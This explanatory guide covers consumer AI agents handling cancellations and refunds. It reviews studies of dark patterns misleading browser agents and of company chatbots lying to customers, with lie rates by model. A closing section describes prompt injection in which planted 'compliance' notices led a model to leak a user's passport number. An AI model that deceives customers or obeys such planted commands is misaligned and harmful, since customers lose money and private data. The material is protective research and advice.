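California's rules on authorized agents for privacy requests have been in use since 2020. An agent can be a person or a business. Software doesn't qualify by itself, but the company that runs it can. Consumer Reports already offers an app, Permission Slip, that sends privacy requests as its users' authorized agent.

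The checks depend on what the agent asks for. If it asks for a copy of the consumer's data, or asks the company to correct or delete it, the company may require the consumer's signed permission. The company may also ask the consumer to verify their identity or confirm the permission directly, but it can't insist on a power of attorney. If the agent asks only that the company stop selling the data, the company may require signed permission but can't make the consumer verify their identity or confirm the permission. A false request to stop sales does little harm, but a false request for a copy could give a stalker someone's address.

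Some companies have demanded too much proof that a consumer authorised an agent. In March 2025 California's privacy regulator fined Honda $632,500 for several violations, including making consumers confirm directly that they had authorised an agent, even for requests to stop selling their data. Companies can also check too little. In a 2019 test of Europe's similar law, the researcher James Pavur requested his fiancée's data in her name and with her consent. About a quarter of the 83 organisations that held data on her sent it without verifying who was asking.

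Automated requests can also burden the people who receive them. In 2021 researchers at Princeton University emailed website operators under invented names to ask how they handled privacy requests. Some operators feared legal action and paid for advice, and the lead researcher apologised.

California's privacy law requires the businesses it covers to obey some requests sent by software. For example, users can set certain browsers to send every website a signal that means "do not sell my data". In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring such signals, among other violations.

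Lawmakers could extend the same approach to cancellations and refunds. Cancelling a $10 app is like asking a company to stop selling data, so signed permission should be enough. Sending a refund to a new bank account is more like asking for someone's data, which justifies checking directly with the customer.

### Telling a security check from obstruction

An agent that meets a check, or a person who judges one, can ask three questions about it.

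Whether a fraud check is in proportion to the risk depends on how much loss it prevents and how much of honest customers' time it takes. Suppose one in every 1,000 requests to cancel a gym membership is fraudulent, and each false cancellation costs $50 to put right. Even a perfect check saves an average of only 5 cents per request, while a 20-minute phone call costs an honest customer $5 if their time is worth $15 an hour. Suppose instead that the request is to move a phone number to another company, and a successful thief can steal $5,000. At the same rate of fraud, the check saves up to $5 per request, and a two-minute callback costs the customer 50 cents.

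One way to judge an identity check is to compare it with what the company required at sign-up. A shop that accepted a customer with an email address and a card can't easily explain why it requires a passport to close the account. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because some later actions are riskier than joining. An older account may hold money that someone could steal.

A company's check may require the customer to take part briefly, for example by approving a message in the company's app. But if an honest agent with the customer's permission can't pass the check, and the customer can't complete it for the agent, the check amounts to a ban on agents.

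| Check | Proportionate? | Same at sign-up? | Can an honest delegate pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback to the account holder before a carrier changes a plan | Yes | Usually, since carriers identify new customers | Yes, if the customer can take a call |
| Code sent to the customer before a refund goes to a new bank account | Yes | Often not, but the risk is higher | Yes, if the customer enters the code |
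| Passport scan to cancel a $10 app | No | No | Only by sending the passport |
| Ban on agents in a sale of limited-edition shoes | Probably, to give all buyers a fair chance | Not applicable | No |
| Ban on agents asking where a refund is | No | No | No |

The last two rows resemble the two parts of Musinsa's policy. Fairness is a good reason to keep software from competing for scarce goods, but that reason doesn't apply to refund questions, because a customer who asks about a refund isn't competing with anyone.

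### When the company still refuses

Even if a check fails this test, the agent should respect it. It shouldn't solve a puzzle meant to prove that a human is present, disguise its browser, or switch to a new internet address after a block. If it does any of these, the user could lose the account, and the agent's maker could face a claim like Facebook's.

The best objection to an agent identifying itself is that dishonest agents may get further, since Korean call-centre staff recognise many agents by their introductions. If companies reject every agent that identifies itself, makers will have a reason to stop identifying them. Companies therefore have a good reason to offer honest agents a way in. An agent still shouldn't risk a user's account by hiding what it is, especially when the user can often finish the task in a few minutes.

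After a refusal, the agent should give the user what they need to finish the task themselves. It might say, "The gym won't discuss your account with an AI. Call this number before 20 December, give membership number 4471, and ask for written confirmation. I can also draft an email for you to send yourself." It should also save the refusal as evidence that the user tried to cancel. If the company offers a callback, the agent should tell the user when to expect it and what to agree to, since the user's limits on offers and fees don't bind the employee who calls.

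## Getting through obstructive websites

In one large experiment from 2025, dark patterns worked on AI agents about twice as often as on people. Software doesn't get tired or bored, which should help an agent get through extra pages and buried links once a website lets it in. But that doesn't help if the agent treats a page's claims as true, overlooks boxes that are already ticked, or stops at the first result that looks good enough.

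### How a browser agent reads a page

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides a browser agent's loop into observing, planning and acting. Besides taking a screenshot, the agent's program may collect the page's HTML or its accessibility tree, an outline that browsers produce for screen readers. Some programs shorten the HTML to its main elements or draw a numbered box around each link and button, so the model can reply with an action such as "click 7".

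A dark pattern can trick the agent at any of these stages. What the agent misses while observing depends on what its program collects. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that worked only from screenshots with agents that also received HTML. The screenshot-only agents avoided 66% of pop-up advertisements and the others avoided at least 93%, perhaps because the code listed close buttons that were hard to see on the screen. The screenshot-only agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, avoiding 84% of them, while the others avoided 45% to 69%. In some of these cases, the box around the fake button left out the small word "Advertisement" above it.

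While planning, the model may accept a false claim or misread a confusing question. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) describes an agent that was asked whether the user opposed "not allowing" a site to share personal data. The agent identified the double negative as a trick and worked out that it meant "allow", but still answered yes, which permitted the sharing.

An agent can click the correct button and still get a result the user didn't want. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a shop that automatically adds a warranty to the basket. Clicking "checkout" is the correct next step, but the user ends up paying for the warranty. A cancellation page with "move me to the basic plan" already ticked would cause the same problem.

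The quickest way past a barrier on an obstructive website is often the one the company prefers. A cookie pop-up, for example, may let visitors accept everything with one click but make them open several menus to refuse. Ersoy and colleagues found that the agents best at clearing barriers were also the most likely to take the route the company preferred.

### Tests of individual dark patterns

Cuvin and colleagues built 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet for under $30. They used AI to generate websites for 600 of the tasks and made two versions of each website, one with a dark pattern and one without. The other 100 tasks use saved copies of real websites, which have no pattern-free version. Six agents attempted each task ten times, with at most 15 steps per attempt, and 200 people tried samples of the same tasks.

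On the websites without dark patterns, every agent succeeded in more than 98% of attempts. On the websites with them, the dark patterns worked in 60% to 79% of agents' attempts and 31% of people's. Obstruction, the most effective kind, worked about 97% of the time against four agents that shared a simple program, 89% against two more developed agents, and 44% against people.

The 97% covers designs that prevent people from comparing prices as well as those that obstruct cancellation, so it isn't a failure rate for cancellations alone. The tasks are easier than real cancellations in one respect, because there is always a way around the design, whereas a gym may accept cancellations only by phone. Even so, the gap between agents and people is large enough to matter.

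Warning the agents helped only partly. When Cuvin and colleagues added descriptions of common dark patterns to the agents' instructions, the patterns' average success rate against the four simple agents fell from 75% to 63%. When they also told each agent which kind of pattern the site contained, the rate fell to 46%. An agent on a real website would have to work that out on its own, and in a separate test, models spotted the pattern in only 63% to 73% of tasks. The warnings helped least where the agent needed several actions to get around the pattern, as it often does when cancelling.

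Ersoy and colleagues built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. When one pattern was on, the six agents they tested fell for it 41% of the time on average. Obstruction again worked best, at 52% on average, though Skyvern fell for it 94% of the time and Agent-E only 13%.

In two-thirds of its attempts, Agent-E avoided the pattern but failed the task, so it wasn't more careful than Skyvern. Recordings from the three weakest agents suggest that most such results were accidental, because the agents got stuck or gave up before they reached the pattern. A better measure is how often an agent finishes the task without falling for the pattern, and none of the six scored above 22% on it.

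Several dark patterns together can also trick an agent that would avoid each one alone. An agent asked to read a news article ignored a request for donations when it was the only dark pattern on the site. After Ersoy and colleagues added three obstructive pop-ups, the agent clicked on things behind them and pressed "donate now".

Guo and colleagues tested agents on 55 live websites, using a browser extension to insert dark patterns into the pages. Across 313 tasks, the five agents avoided between 62% and 68% of the patterns, about as many as the 29 human participants, who avoided 68%. People did about as well in Cuvin and colleagues' experiment, so the two studies' results differ in how well the agents did.

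One reason is that SusBench has no obstruction category. Another is that the same label can cover very different designs. Agents avoided 93% of the false popularity claims in SusBench, while similar claims in DECEPTICON usually worked on them. In the example Guo and colleagues show, the claim promotes a free trial with a clear "No, thanks" button. Refusing something the user never asked for is probably easier than ignoring a popularity claim when choosing what to buy.

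People and agents had the most trouble with the same three patterns: confusing wording, which they avoided 45% of the time, pre-selected options (29%) and hidden information (11%). A company can easily put all three into a cancellation page.

### CAVEAT: a whole shop that steers

These experiments mostly test whether an agent falls for a trap. An agent can avoid every trap and still make a poor choice, for instance by accepting the first decent product it finds. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) measured this in September 2026 using nine imitation marketplaces, including a general shop, a food delivery service and a holiday lodging site.

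Each task has exactly one best answer, such as the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. Li and colleagues ran every task in two versions of a marketplace with the same products, prices and facts. In one version, they switched on eight mechanisms that favour products other than the best one. None of the mechanisms involves a false statement, and the agent can find every relevant fact before it pays.

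Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts when the marketplace did not steer them and 17.3% when it did. With steering, they bought one of the six products that the marketplace was promoting in 63% of attempts, compared with 1% when nothing promoted those products. Even the most successful model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol with low reasoning effort, saw its success rate fall from 91% to 54%.

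Li and colleagues also tested that model in the general shop with one mechanism at a time:

| Mechanism | How it works | Best product bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% |
| Sponsored placement | Puts paid listings near the top | 63% |
| Preferential ranking | Sorts favoured products first and pushes others down | 75% |
| Drip pricing | Shows part of the price only later | 83% |
| Defaults and bundling | Selects extras or upgrades in advance | 90% |
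| Promotional framing | Adds discount badges and comparison prices | 93% |
| Friction and obstruction | Adds steps to reach or correct some choices | 95% |
| Trust signals | Displays badges and reviews more prominently | 97% |
| Scarcity and social proof | Points out low stock or popularity | 98% |
| All eight | | 52% |

The mechanisms that decide what the agent sees first did the most harm. In a larger version of the shop, with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6-Sol with high reasoning effort chose correctly 90% of the time without steering, but with steering it failed in all 50 attempts and never went beyond the first page.

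From records of the agents' actions and some further experiments, Li and colleagues identified three ways in which the decisions went wrong.

Premature search closure means that an agent stops looking too soon. Moving a single inferior product into a sponsored slot raised the number of attempts in which agents looked at it from 45 out of 60 to all 60, and the number in which they bought it from 0 to 48. The better position therefore made agents more likely both to see the product and to buy it once they had seen it.

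In objective drift, the agent adopts a priority that the user never stated. In some requests, two qualities mattered equally, such as low weight and long battery life in a laptop. From the products it had looked at, the agent usually bought the one that was best on the quality mentioned first. It did so in 45 of 50 attempts with the qualities in one order and in 41 of 50 with them swapped.

The third failure is premature commitment, in which the agent treats an open question as settled. In one experiment, the search results showed the price of one product's basic version, while the price of the version the user wanted appeared only on the product's own page. GPT-5.6-Terra, a smaller model, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 attempts, and it was this product every time.

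The same habits could easily make a cancellation fail. An agent might stop at the first help page that lists a phone number, accept a cheaper plan because the user once complained about the price, or take "We're sorry to see you go" as proof that the subscription has ended.

### Why newer models did better

In CAVEAT, larger models and more reasoning led agents to buy the best product more often. In the general shop at low reasoning effort, the three sizes of GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol, bought it in 0%, 12% and 52% of attempts. High effort raised Sol's rate to 90%.

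Cuvin and colleagues had found the reverse. The dark patterns' success rate rose from about 40% on the smallest of four Qwen models to 74% on the largest. When they let Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, the rate rose from about 38% to 71%. OpenAI's o3 was about equally vulnerable at every reasoning setting.

The results conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Cuvin and colleagues counted how often a pattern worked, which makes weak agents look resistant when they fail before they could fall for it. The smallest Qwen model completed only 12% of its tasks and the largest 39%, so the larger model was more useful even though it fell for more tricks. Li and colleagues counted only purchases of the best product, so an agent that got stuck received no credit. GPT-5.6-Luna never bought the best product, so its low rate of buying promoted products, 13% of attempts,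 doesn't show that it resisted the promotion.

The scoring doesn't fully explain the results, because Gemini both fell for more patterns and completed fewer tasks when its reasoning allowance rose from medium to the highest level. In one case, a pop-up urged visitors to buy a particular air fryer. Gemini dismissed this as marketing and chose a different one when it had a small allowance, but with a large allowance it closed the pop-up, later reasoned that the message might be a clue to a worthwhile product, and bought that air fryer. More reasoning probably helps when the facts on the page are true, as in CAVEAT, but it can also lead an agent to take an unsupported claim more seriously.

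The models' age probably matters too. All three sizes of GPT-5 scored 0% in the steered shop, and Cuvin and colleagues' main tests used no model newer than GPT-5. The studies differ in all these respects at once, so they can't show how much each contributes. For someone choosing an agent today, a recent model with plenty of reasoning is still probably the better choice.

It is unclear how far this progress extends to cancellations, because Li and colleagues leave out difficult cancellations and returns. Every task in CAVEAT ends with a purchase, and the only friction it adds is extra steps within the shop.

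*Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has since examined how agents, including the newer model GPT6-Luna, choose permissions such as access to photos or files. In the November test, GPT6-Luna granted no more than the task needed in 88% of attempts on a neutral screen. When the screen highlighted and pre-selected a broader permission, the rate fell to 40%, although the model completed the task every time. Two extra confirmation steps lowered its completion rate only from 100% to 96%, while an older model's fell from 96% to 72%. Newer models may therefore cope well with a few extra clicks but still accept the options a company has pre-selected. This test doesn't include cancellations either, so the most relevant evidence is still Cuvin and colleagues' work with models from 2025 and earlier.

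### A procedure for browsing

Li and colleagues used their diagnosis to build CAVEAT-Harness, an addition to the open-source agent program BrowserUse. Before browsing, the model turns the user's request into a fixed list of requirements and preferences, with only the priorities the user stated. Before buying anything, it can also call a tool that makes it justify that it has searched enough and consider whether a missing fact could change the choice.

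The harness raised GPT-5.6-Terra from 12% to 67% in the general shop and GPT-5.6-Sol from 0% to 80% in the 88-page shop. When Li and colleagues put similar advice in the instructions, without the fixed list or the tool, Terra reached only 30% and Sol 13%, although both took nearly as many steps as with the harness. In the 88-page shop, Sol reached 7% with the list alone and 67% with the tool alone. Making an agent prove that it has looked far enough seems to help much more than telling it to be thorough.

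The harness makes each task take about 2.6 times as long, and it requires a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that people can run themselves, scored only 4% with the harness, and 23% after special training. Li and colleagues tried the harness on just four tasks outside the general shop, and Terra improved from 17% to 50% on them. They didn't test it on requests with no single best answer.

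The experiments suggest the following procedure for a cancellation or a similar task, though the evidence for each step comes mostly from shopping:

1. Fix the goal before opening the website. The agent should write down the result it needs, such as "subscription ends by 19 December, no further charges, no new plan". Nothing on the website should change that goal. A cheaper plan may be a good offer, but only the user can decide to accept it.
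2. List every pre-selected item before clicking a button that submits something. This includes ticked boxes, chosen plans and items in a basket. The agent should undo anything the goal doesn't include, check that the change has worked, and then continue.
3. Keep searching past the first route the site offers. If a help page gives only a phone number, the agent should still check the account menu, the billing page, the terms and the original welcome email. It can stop when it finds a route to the goal or has checked all of these places.
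4. Verify the final state somewhere else. A message that appears after a click may be wrong or incomplete, so the agent should reload the account page and look for an end date.
5. Save the confirmation. The agent should keep a copy of the page, the reference number, the end date, and any email from the company.

The second step has the most direct support. Yang and colleagues built a defence called Veer, which predicts what the agent's next click will do, given everything already selected on the site. If the click would cause something the user didn't ask for, Veer first removes the cause, such as a warranty in the basket, and checks that it is gone. On Ersoy and colleagues' test sites, an agent finished 60% of its tasks safely without this defence and 85% with it. When Veer only blocked the harmful click, the agent finished just 50% safely, because it often couldn't complete the task. An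 agent that finds an unwanted box ticked should therefore untick it rather than abandon the page.

A second check can catch some of the mistakes an agent makes in reading a page. *Visual Authority Drift* describes a defence in which the agent writes out the available options as text and a separate run of the same model judges them without seeing the screenshot, so highlighting and colour can't directly influence the second judgement. With this check, GPT6-Luna chose the right permission every time on the screens that had misled it. A weaker model still failed when it had to choose two permissions at once. The check also depends on the first run listing every option, so it can't help if the agent never noticed the cancel link.

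An agent carrying out the third step can set off a website's bot detection if it loads pages too quickly, so it should search at a moderate pace. Li and colleagues imitated such detection in their marketplaces, where 12 requests within 10 seconds brought up a puzzle.

The fourth step matters because small risks add up over several pages. If an agent handles each of three traps correctly 90% of the time, it gets through all three only 73% of the time. Without a final check, users in the other 27% of cases may believe that they have cancelled when they haven't. If the check catches nine out of ten of these failures, users are left with that false belief in fewer than 3% of cases.

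### Cancelling a magazine subscription, page by page

Suppose a user pays $12 a month for a magazine, and the next payment is due on 20 December. They ask their agent to cancel before then and decline all offers. The magazine allows online cancellation, but its website makes it difficult.

| What the page shows | Wrong action | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| An account page with large "Upgrade" and "Contact us" buttons, and a small grey "Renewal settings" link at the bottom | Report that customers can cancel only by phone | Scroll to the end, read every link and open "Renewal settings" |
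| The heading "Cancel subscription", a red "Stop my payments" button, small print saying that payments restart on 20 March, and a pale "End subscription" link | Click the red button, which only pauses the subscription | Compare the small print with the goal and click "End subscription" |
| A question about the reason for leaving, above a ticked box for a $4 digital edition | Click "Continue" with the box still ticked | Skip the question if possible, untick the box, check that it stays unticked and continue |
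| A green tick and "We're sorry to see you go", with a "Confirm cancellation" button further down | Tell the user that the subscription has ended | Scroll down and click "Confirm cancellation" |
| A reference number and an end date of 19 December | Close the browser without saving anything | Save the page, then reload the account page and check that it gives the same end date |

The red button could be the most expensive trap. The payments do stop at first, so the user sees no charge in January or February and has no reason to suspect a mistake. On 20 March, the magazine starts charging $12 a month again. In Einav and colleagues' model, the average subscriber thinks about a subscription once every five or six months. If the user takes that long to notice the new charges, the mistake costs about $65. An agent acting for a customer in California should first look for the cancel button that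 state law requires beside such offers.

The false final page is easier to deal with, because the account page will still show the subscription as active. The agent can go back and look for the step it missed. If the subscription is still active after a second attempt, the agent should save copies of the pages, tell the user the cancellation hasn't worked, and try the magazine's chat or phone line before the next payment is due.

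## Answering a company agent that denies or misleads

When a user's agent can't complete a cancellation or refund on a company's website, it will often try the company's chat next, where another AI agent may answer. Unlike a misleading web page, a company agent can answer every objection with a new reason. Some of those reasons may be false, so the user's agent needs a way to decide which to believe.

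### An experiment that separates lying from ignorance

Measuring how often company agents lie is hard because a false statement may just be a mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, a test that first checks whether a model knows the right answer. This is the closest experiment to what a consumer's agent faces, since AI models play both the company and the customer.

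The test has 112 cases from eight kinds of customer service: retail refunds, airline refunds, security deposits, subscription cancellations, billing disputes, health insurance claims, vehicle recalls and debt collection. Each case is based on a real law or a published policy. In 64 cases the rule favours the customer. In the other 48 the company is right to refuse. These cases test whether a model can recognise a justified refusal.

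Each case works as follows:

1. The model reads the policy and the customer's record, then answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to the original card. No customer is present and nothing is at stake. The researchers score the case for lying only if the model answers correctly.
2. The model then plays the company agent with one of three private notes. The control note asks it to follow the policy. The incentive note gives it a business objective, such as avoiding cash refunds, but doesn't mention lying. The instruction note tells it to deny the customer's entitlement and give a false reason.
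3. A simulated customer, played by the small model GPT-4o-mini, contacts the agent with low, medium or high trust in it. The customer can always look up the policy, but is less likely to do so when its trust is high.
4. Within ten turns, the agent has to take a final action, such as refunding the card or issuing store credit. The software records this action, because an agent can write that a refund is done without issuing it.
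5. Another model, GPT-5.1, reads the conversation and looks for false claims. A claim counts as a lie only if the judge can quote the agent's exact words.

Averaged over 18 models, the agents lied in about a quarter of the scored cases with the incentive note and about 69% with the instruction note. With the control note, no model with a reported result lied in more than 2.1% of cases. The averages hide big differences between models, as these results with low-trust customers show:

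| Model | Lied with an incentive | Lied when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

How much a wrongful denial reveals about a company's instructions therefore depends heavily on the model. If an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash denies a refund despite having information that the customer is owed one, there is a good chance that someone told it to. The same denial from DeepSeek-V4-Pro is weaker evidence of such an instruction. But customers rarely know which model they are dealing with.

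The incentive note is more forceful than its name suggests. In the refund cases, it describes a cash payout as a serious failure and instructs the agent to avoid one "by any means available to you in the conversation". An agent told only what refunds cost the company might lie less often. In about a third of the conversations with incentive-driven lies, the agent also told the customer about the option the company owed them. Excluding these conversations lowers the rate from 22% to 15% for the 15 models with the necessary records.

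### How customers caught the lies

The customer's initial trust had little effect on how often agents lied, but a large effect on whether the lies worked. Among the 11 models that often lied when they had an incentive, customers who started with low trust detected 72% of the lies, compared with 32% for those who started with high trust. The share of lies that succeeded was 18% with low trust and 58% with high trust. In most of the domains, a lie counted as successful if the customer didn't notice it and didn't get what the company owed.

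Part of this difference comes from the experiment's instructions, which told high-trust customers to accept plausible explanations. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how real people behave. But customers at every trust level had the same access to the policy, so the results do show how much it matters to look up the policy and insist on it. A user's agent can look up every claim without worrying about seeming rude.

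Low-trust customers caught 95% of the lies from instructed agents, compared with 72% from agents with only an incentive, possibly because instructed agents used more tactics at once, which gave the customer more to notice. A single plausible falsehood from an otherwise helpful agent may be harder to catch than an elaborate excuse.

### Lies about subscriptions, and training agents to lie less

The researchers also sorted 4,000 lies by tactic. In subscription cases, 95% of the lies invented or misstated a company rule, and 90% involved pressure or delay. In one case, a customer on a monthly plan had heard that they would have to repay a $24 discount if they left. The company agent admitted that this was wrong, but then made up an account review and asked the customer to stay for one more billing cycle. The correction made the invented review more believable. A user's agent should therefore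 check each claim separately, even when the company agent has just told the truth.

About three-quarters of the 4,000 lies came from agents that were instructed to lie and had sample excuses in their notes. The percentages therefore mostly describe what agents do when a company tells them to lie.

The researchers also tried to change how often Llama 3.1 8B lied by training it on its own conversations. Training on conversations in which customers got what the company owed them reduced its lying under the incentive from 51% to 40% of cases. Training on conversations that ended the way the company preferred didn't clearly increase lying, which is mild evidence against the worry that rewarding an agent for keeping money will teach it to lie. But only 10% of the original conversations had ended that way, so the model had few examples to learn from.

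The researchers also selected training conversations by whether the judge had found a lie in them. This didn't clearly change how often the model lied, but in conversations without an incentive, the share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41% to about 77%. Surprisingly, this rise happened whether they had selected for lying or for honesty. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that an auditor should count both the false claims an agent makes and the customers who lose money to them.

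KnownLieBench covers only entitlements with a yes-or-no answer, but real disputes are often about amounts, such as how much of the price of a spoiled holiday a hotel should refund. The company agent in the benchmark is also given the correct policy. A real one may be working from an outdated help page, so it may make more honest mistakes than the models tested.

### Company agents that pay too readily

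A company agent with no reason to save money can behave very differently. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ServiceBench, which contains 2,500 complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services, based on public exchanges between customers and companies on X. The simulated customers revealed their stories gradually, so a good agent had to ask questions before proposing a solution.

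Many agents offered compensation before the customer had finished explaining the problem. Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had given less than a fifth of their story. GPT-4o mini did so in 63% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 31%, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro had usually made an offer by its second reply. Very aggressive customers could also push agents into conceding too much.

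The two experiments measure different kinds of payment. Ng and colleagues studied goodwill payments, which a company chooses to make, and their agents were not told to cut costs or given a full policy manual. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was in both tests, and it lied often in one and paid fairly quickly in the other. This suggests that a company agent's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions from the company, although the tests differ in too many ways to prove it.

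A user's agent should start by assuming that the company agent will help, and should give all the relevant facts in its first message. When Ng and colleagues gave company agents the full story at the start, the agents handled complaints better and offered somewhat more money. The user's agent should still compare a quick offer with what the user is owed, because a $20 credit is a bad deal for someone entitled to a $70 refund.

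Companies can train their agents to be less generous. After Ng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to handle complaints better, its average goodwill offer fell by nearly half, while its quality score rose from 2.95 to 3.58 out of 5. If a user's agent relies on pushing weak company agents into overpaying, that tactic will probably stop working.

### Why a duty to pay doesn't stop overcharging

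Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied how a company's legal or contractual duty to solve a customer's problem affects dealings between the two sides' AI agents. Their experiment imitates services such as car repair, where the seller knows better than the buyer what is wrong. GPT-5.1 played four expert sellers and four consumers in each market.

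Each consumer had either a small problem or a big one, and only the experts knew which. A cheap treatment solved small problems and an expensive one solved both kinds. The markets had one of three rules:

- With no rule, an expert could supply the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, whether or not it solved the problem.
- Under verifiability, consumers could see which treatment they got, so the expert had to charge the price for that treatment.
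- Under liability, the expert had to solve the problem but could still charge the higher price for the cheap treatment.

In one-round markets with no rule, experts with no special objective always planned to cheat, and every consumer stayed away. Under liability, all consumers took part because they could count on a solution. Experts still overcharged them unless researchers had told the experts to care about fairness or both sides' total gains. A company that has to refund a customer may similarly deduct an invented "processing fee", so a user's agent should check every deduction as well as the refund itself.

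When the markets without liability lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and consumers took part even though experts kept cheating them. The consumer agents looked mainly at prices and did little to punish fraud. In one version, they could recognise the experts who had cheated them before, but the four together still earned $55, when they would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market. A user's agent could make the same mistake by accepting a cheap plan from a company that has already overcharged its user twice. The agent should keep a record of false claims and unexpected charges and consult it before the next deal.

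The experiment used only one model in a very simplified market, and Erlei and Meub didn't test liability over repeated rounds. The results are better evidence about how consumer agents go wrong than about how much a particular law would help.

### Checking a company agent's claims

Once the user's agent knows the entitlement and where it comes from, it can handle a denial in six steps:

1. Check each claimed policy against its source. A message such as "sale items aren't refundable, and there's a $15 return fee" contains two claims. The agent should look for each one in the contract, the published policy and the law. A real rule may also have exceptions that the company agent left out.
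2. Ask for the rule and its location. If the agent can't find the rule, it can ask, "Which section of your terms says that?" It should then open the page, because a company agent can invent a section number as easily as a policy.
3. Restate the entitlement. One sentence with the source is enough, and the agent can use the same sentence each time. This keeps the conversation on the refund when the company agent brings up a bonus or a technical problem.
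4. Ask for a yes or no. "Will you refund $70 to the original card?" is hard to answer vaguely. A "no" gives the customer a refusal to appeal. After a "yes", the agent should get a date and a reference number, then check that the money arrives.
5. Request a human. The agent should do this if the company agent repeats a claim after seeing the rule that contradicts it, or won't answer the yes-or-no question. If the chat has stopped making progress, the agent should leave it and try another route.
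6. Record the exchange. The agent should save the full text, the times and any pages the company agent linked to.

Agents can easily neglect the fifth step. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 models as users' agents in refunds, bills and other negotiations. When an institution falsely claimed that its offer was final and that nobody else could review it, the models asked to escalate in only 56% of cases.

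California's AB 1609 will make it easier to reach a human at large companies from January. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill defines a customer service agent as a natural person, so a transfer to a second chatbot shouldn't count as reaching an agent. PYMNTS reports that the software companies Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to a human into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes.

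A commenter on Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) predicts that some companies will book a call for the next day, which the law allows, and then claim that the customer didn't pick up. The user's agent should therefore save a record of the appointment and, if the company doesn't call, a copy of the phone's call log.

The customer's only evidence may be the record their agent keeps. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) makes this point about purchases, where the agent may have the only record of the terms the shop displayed when the agent accepted them. A similar problem arises if a chat disappears when its window is closed. The agent should save each message as it arrives, since the company may end the chat without warning.

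Liu's results also suggest that developers should write a procedure like this into the agent's program. A simple rule-based agent shared relevant evidence, kept its user's limit secret, escalated when told an offer was "final", and asked its user before accepting a doubtful offer. It succeeded in 92% of cases, compared with 75% for the best language model tested. The comparison favors the simple agent, because its rules drew on knowledge of how the test worked and the test left out the leading commercial models. It also doesn't show how much checking sources would help.

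### Telling a lie from an error

A single false answer rarely shows whether a company agent is lying or mistaken, because chatbots sometimes invent answers that sound like policy when they don't know the real one (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026).

The first reply should quote the correct rule and ask for the refund, whether the company agent is mistaken or lying. If it made a mistake, it can use the rule to correct itself. If it was lying, it has to address the rule or repeat a statement that the customer can prove false. Accusing it of lying doesn't strengthen the refund request and may insult an employee who reads the chat later.

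The company agent's response to a correction is more informative than its first false claim. Suppose that 100 company agents have made a false claim. Twenty of them have an instruction or incentive to deny refunds, and the other 80 are just unreliable. When the user's agent quotes the correct rule, perhaps 60% of the obstructive agents repeat the claim, but only 10% of the unreliable ones do. Then 20 agents repeat it, 12 of them obstructive and 8 unreliable. A repeated claim therefore raises the chance of obstruction from 20% to 60%, which is a good reason to ask for a human but doesn't prove that the company agent is lying.

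A user's agent can also borrow an idea from KnownLieBench and ask a general question before describing the case, such as "How do you refund faulty goods returned within 30 days?" If the company agent answers correctly and then denies the same rule to this customer, ignorance is a less likely explanation. The company agent may still have misunderstood the case, but the customer can quote its correct answer either way.

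Researchers who can look inside a model may eventually have better evidence. In a small pilot with two models, KnownLieBench found that an internal signal linked to the customer's entitlement was weaker at the start of an answer when the prompt told the model to deny that entitlement. The paper warns that this signal doesn't directly measure belief or intent.

Whether a false claim was a mistake or deliberate matters more once the customer has the refund or has given up on the chat. If it was a mistake, the company should correct its help page. If many customers have received the same false claim after quoting the correct rule, a regulator may want to see the company's instructions to its agent. The user's agent should report the company agent's exact words and let the regulator decide whether the claim was deliberate.

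### Instructions hidden in a company's messages

Some messages are written to control the user's agent rather than persuade it. A language model receives its user's instructions and the company's messages as text, and it can mistake a command planted in a message for an instruction from its user. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The command might look like an automated notice telling AI agents to reveal personal details or accept an offer.

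In Liu's experiment, models followed such planted instructions 5% to 57% of the time when they encountered them. One model responded to a fake compliance check by giving out its user's passport number and home address, neither of which the dispute required. Even the model with the best overall results followed planted instructions 25% of the time.

The safest rule is for the consumer's agent to treat everything the company sends as untrusted text. That text can contain facts to check, offers to consider and requests to weigh against the mandate, but it can't change the agent's goal or permissions. A genuine request may look much like one planted to manipulate the agent. If a company asks for a customer's address to confirm the account, the agent should give it only if the mandate allows, even if the message says AI agents must comply.

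Telling the model to be careful probably isn't enough. Liu added a checklist of duties to one model's prompt, and it made no clear difference to the model's success. A separate program that blocked unauthorised commitments stopped nearly all unauthorised deals, but it didn't stop the model from revealing private information, because it didn't read outgoing messages. A developer therefore also needs to check messages before the agent sends them. Keeping the consumer's passport number out of the agent's files is safer still when the job doesn't require it.

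A user's agent also shouldn't plant instructions in its messages to make a company's agent issue a refund, because that could get the user investigated for fraud even if the claim is valid.

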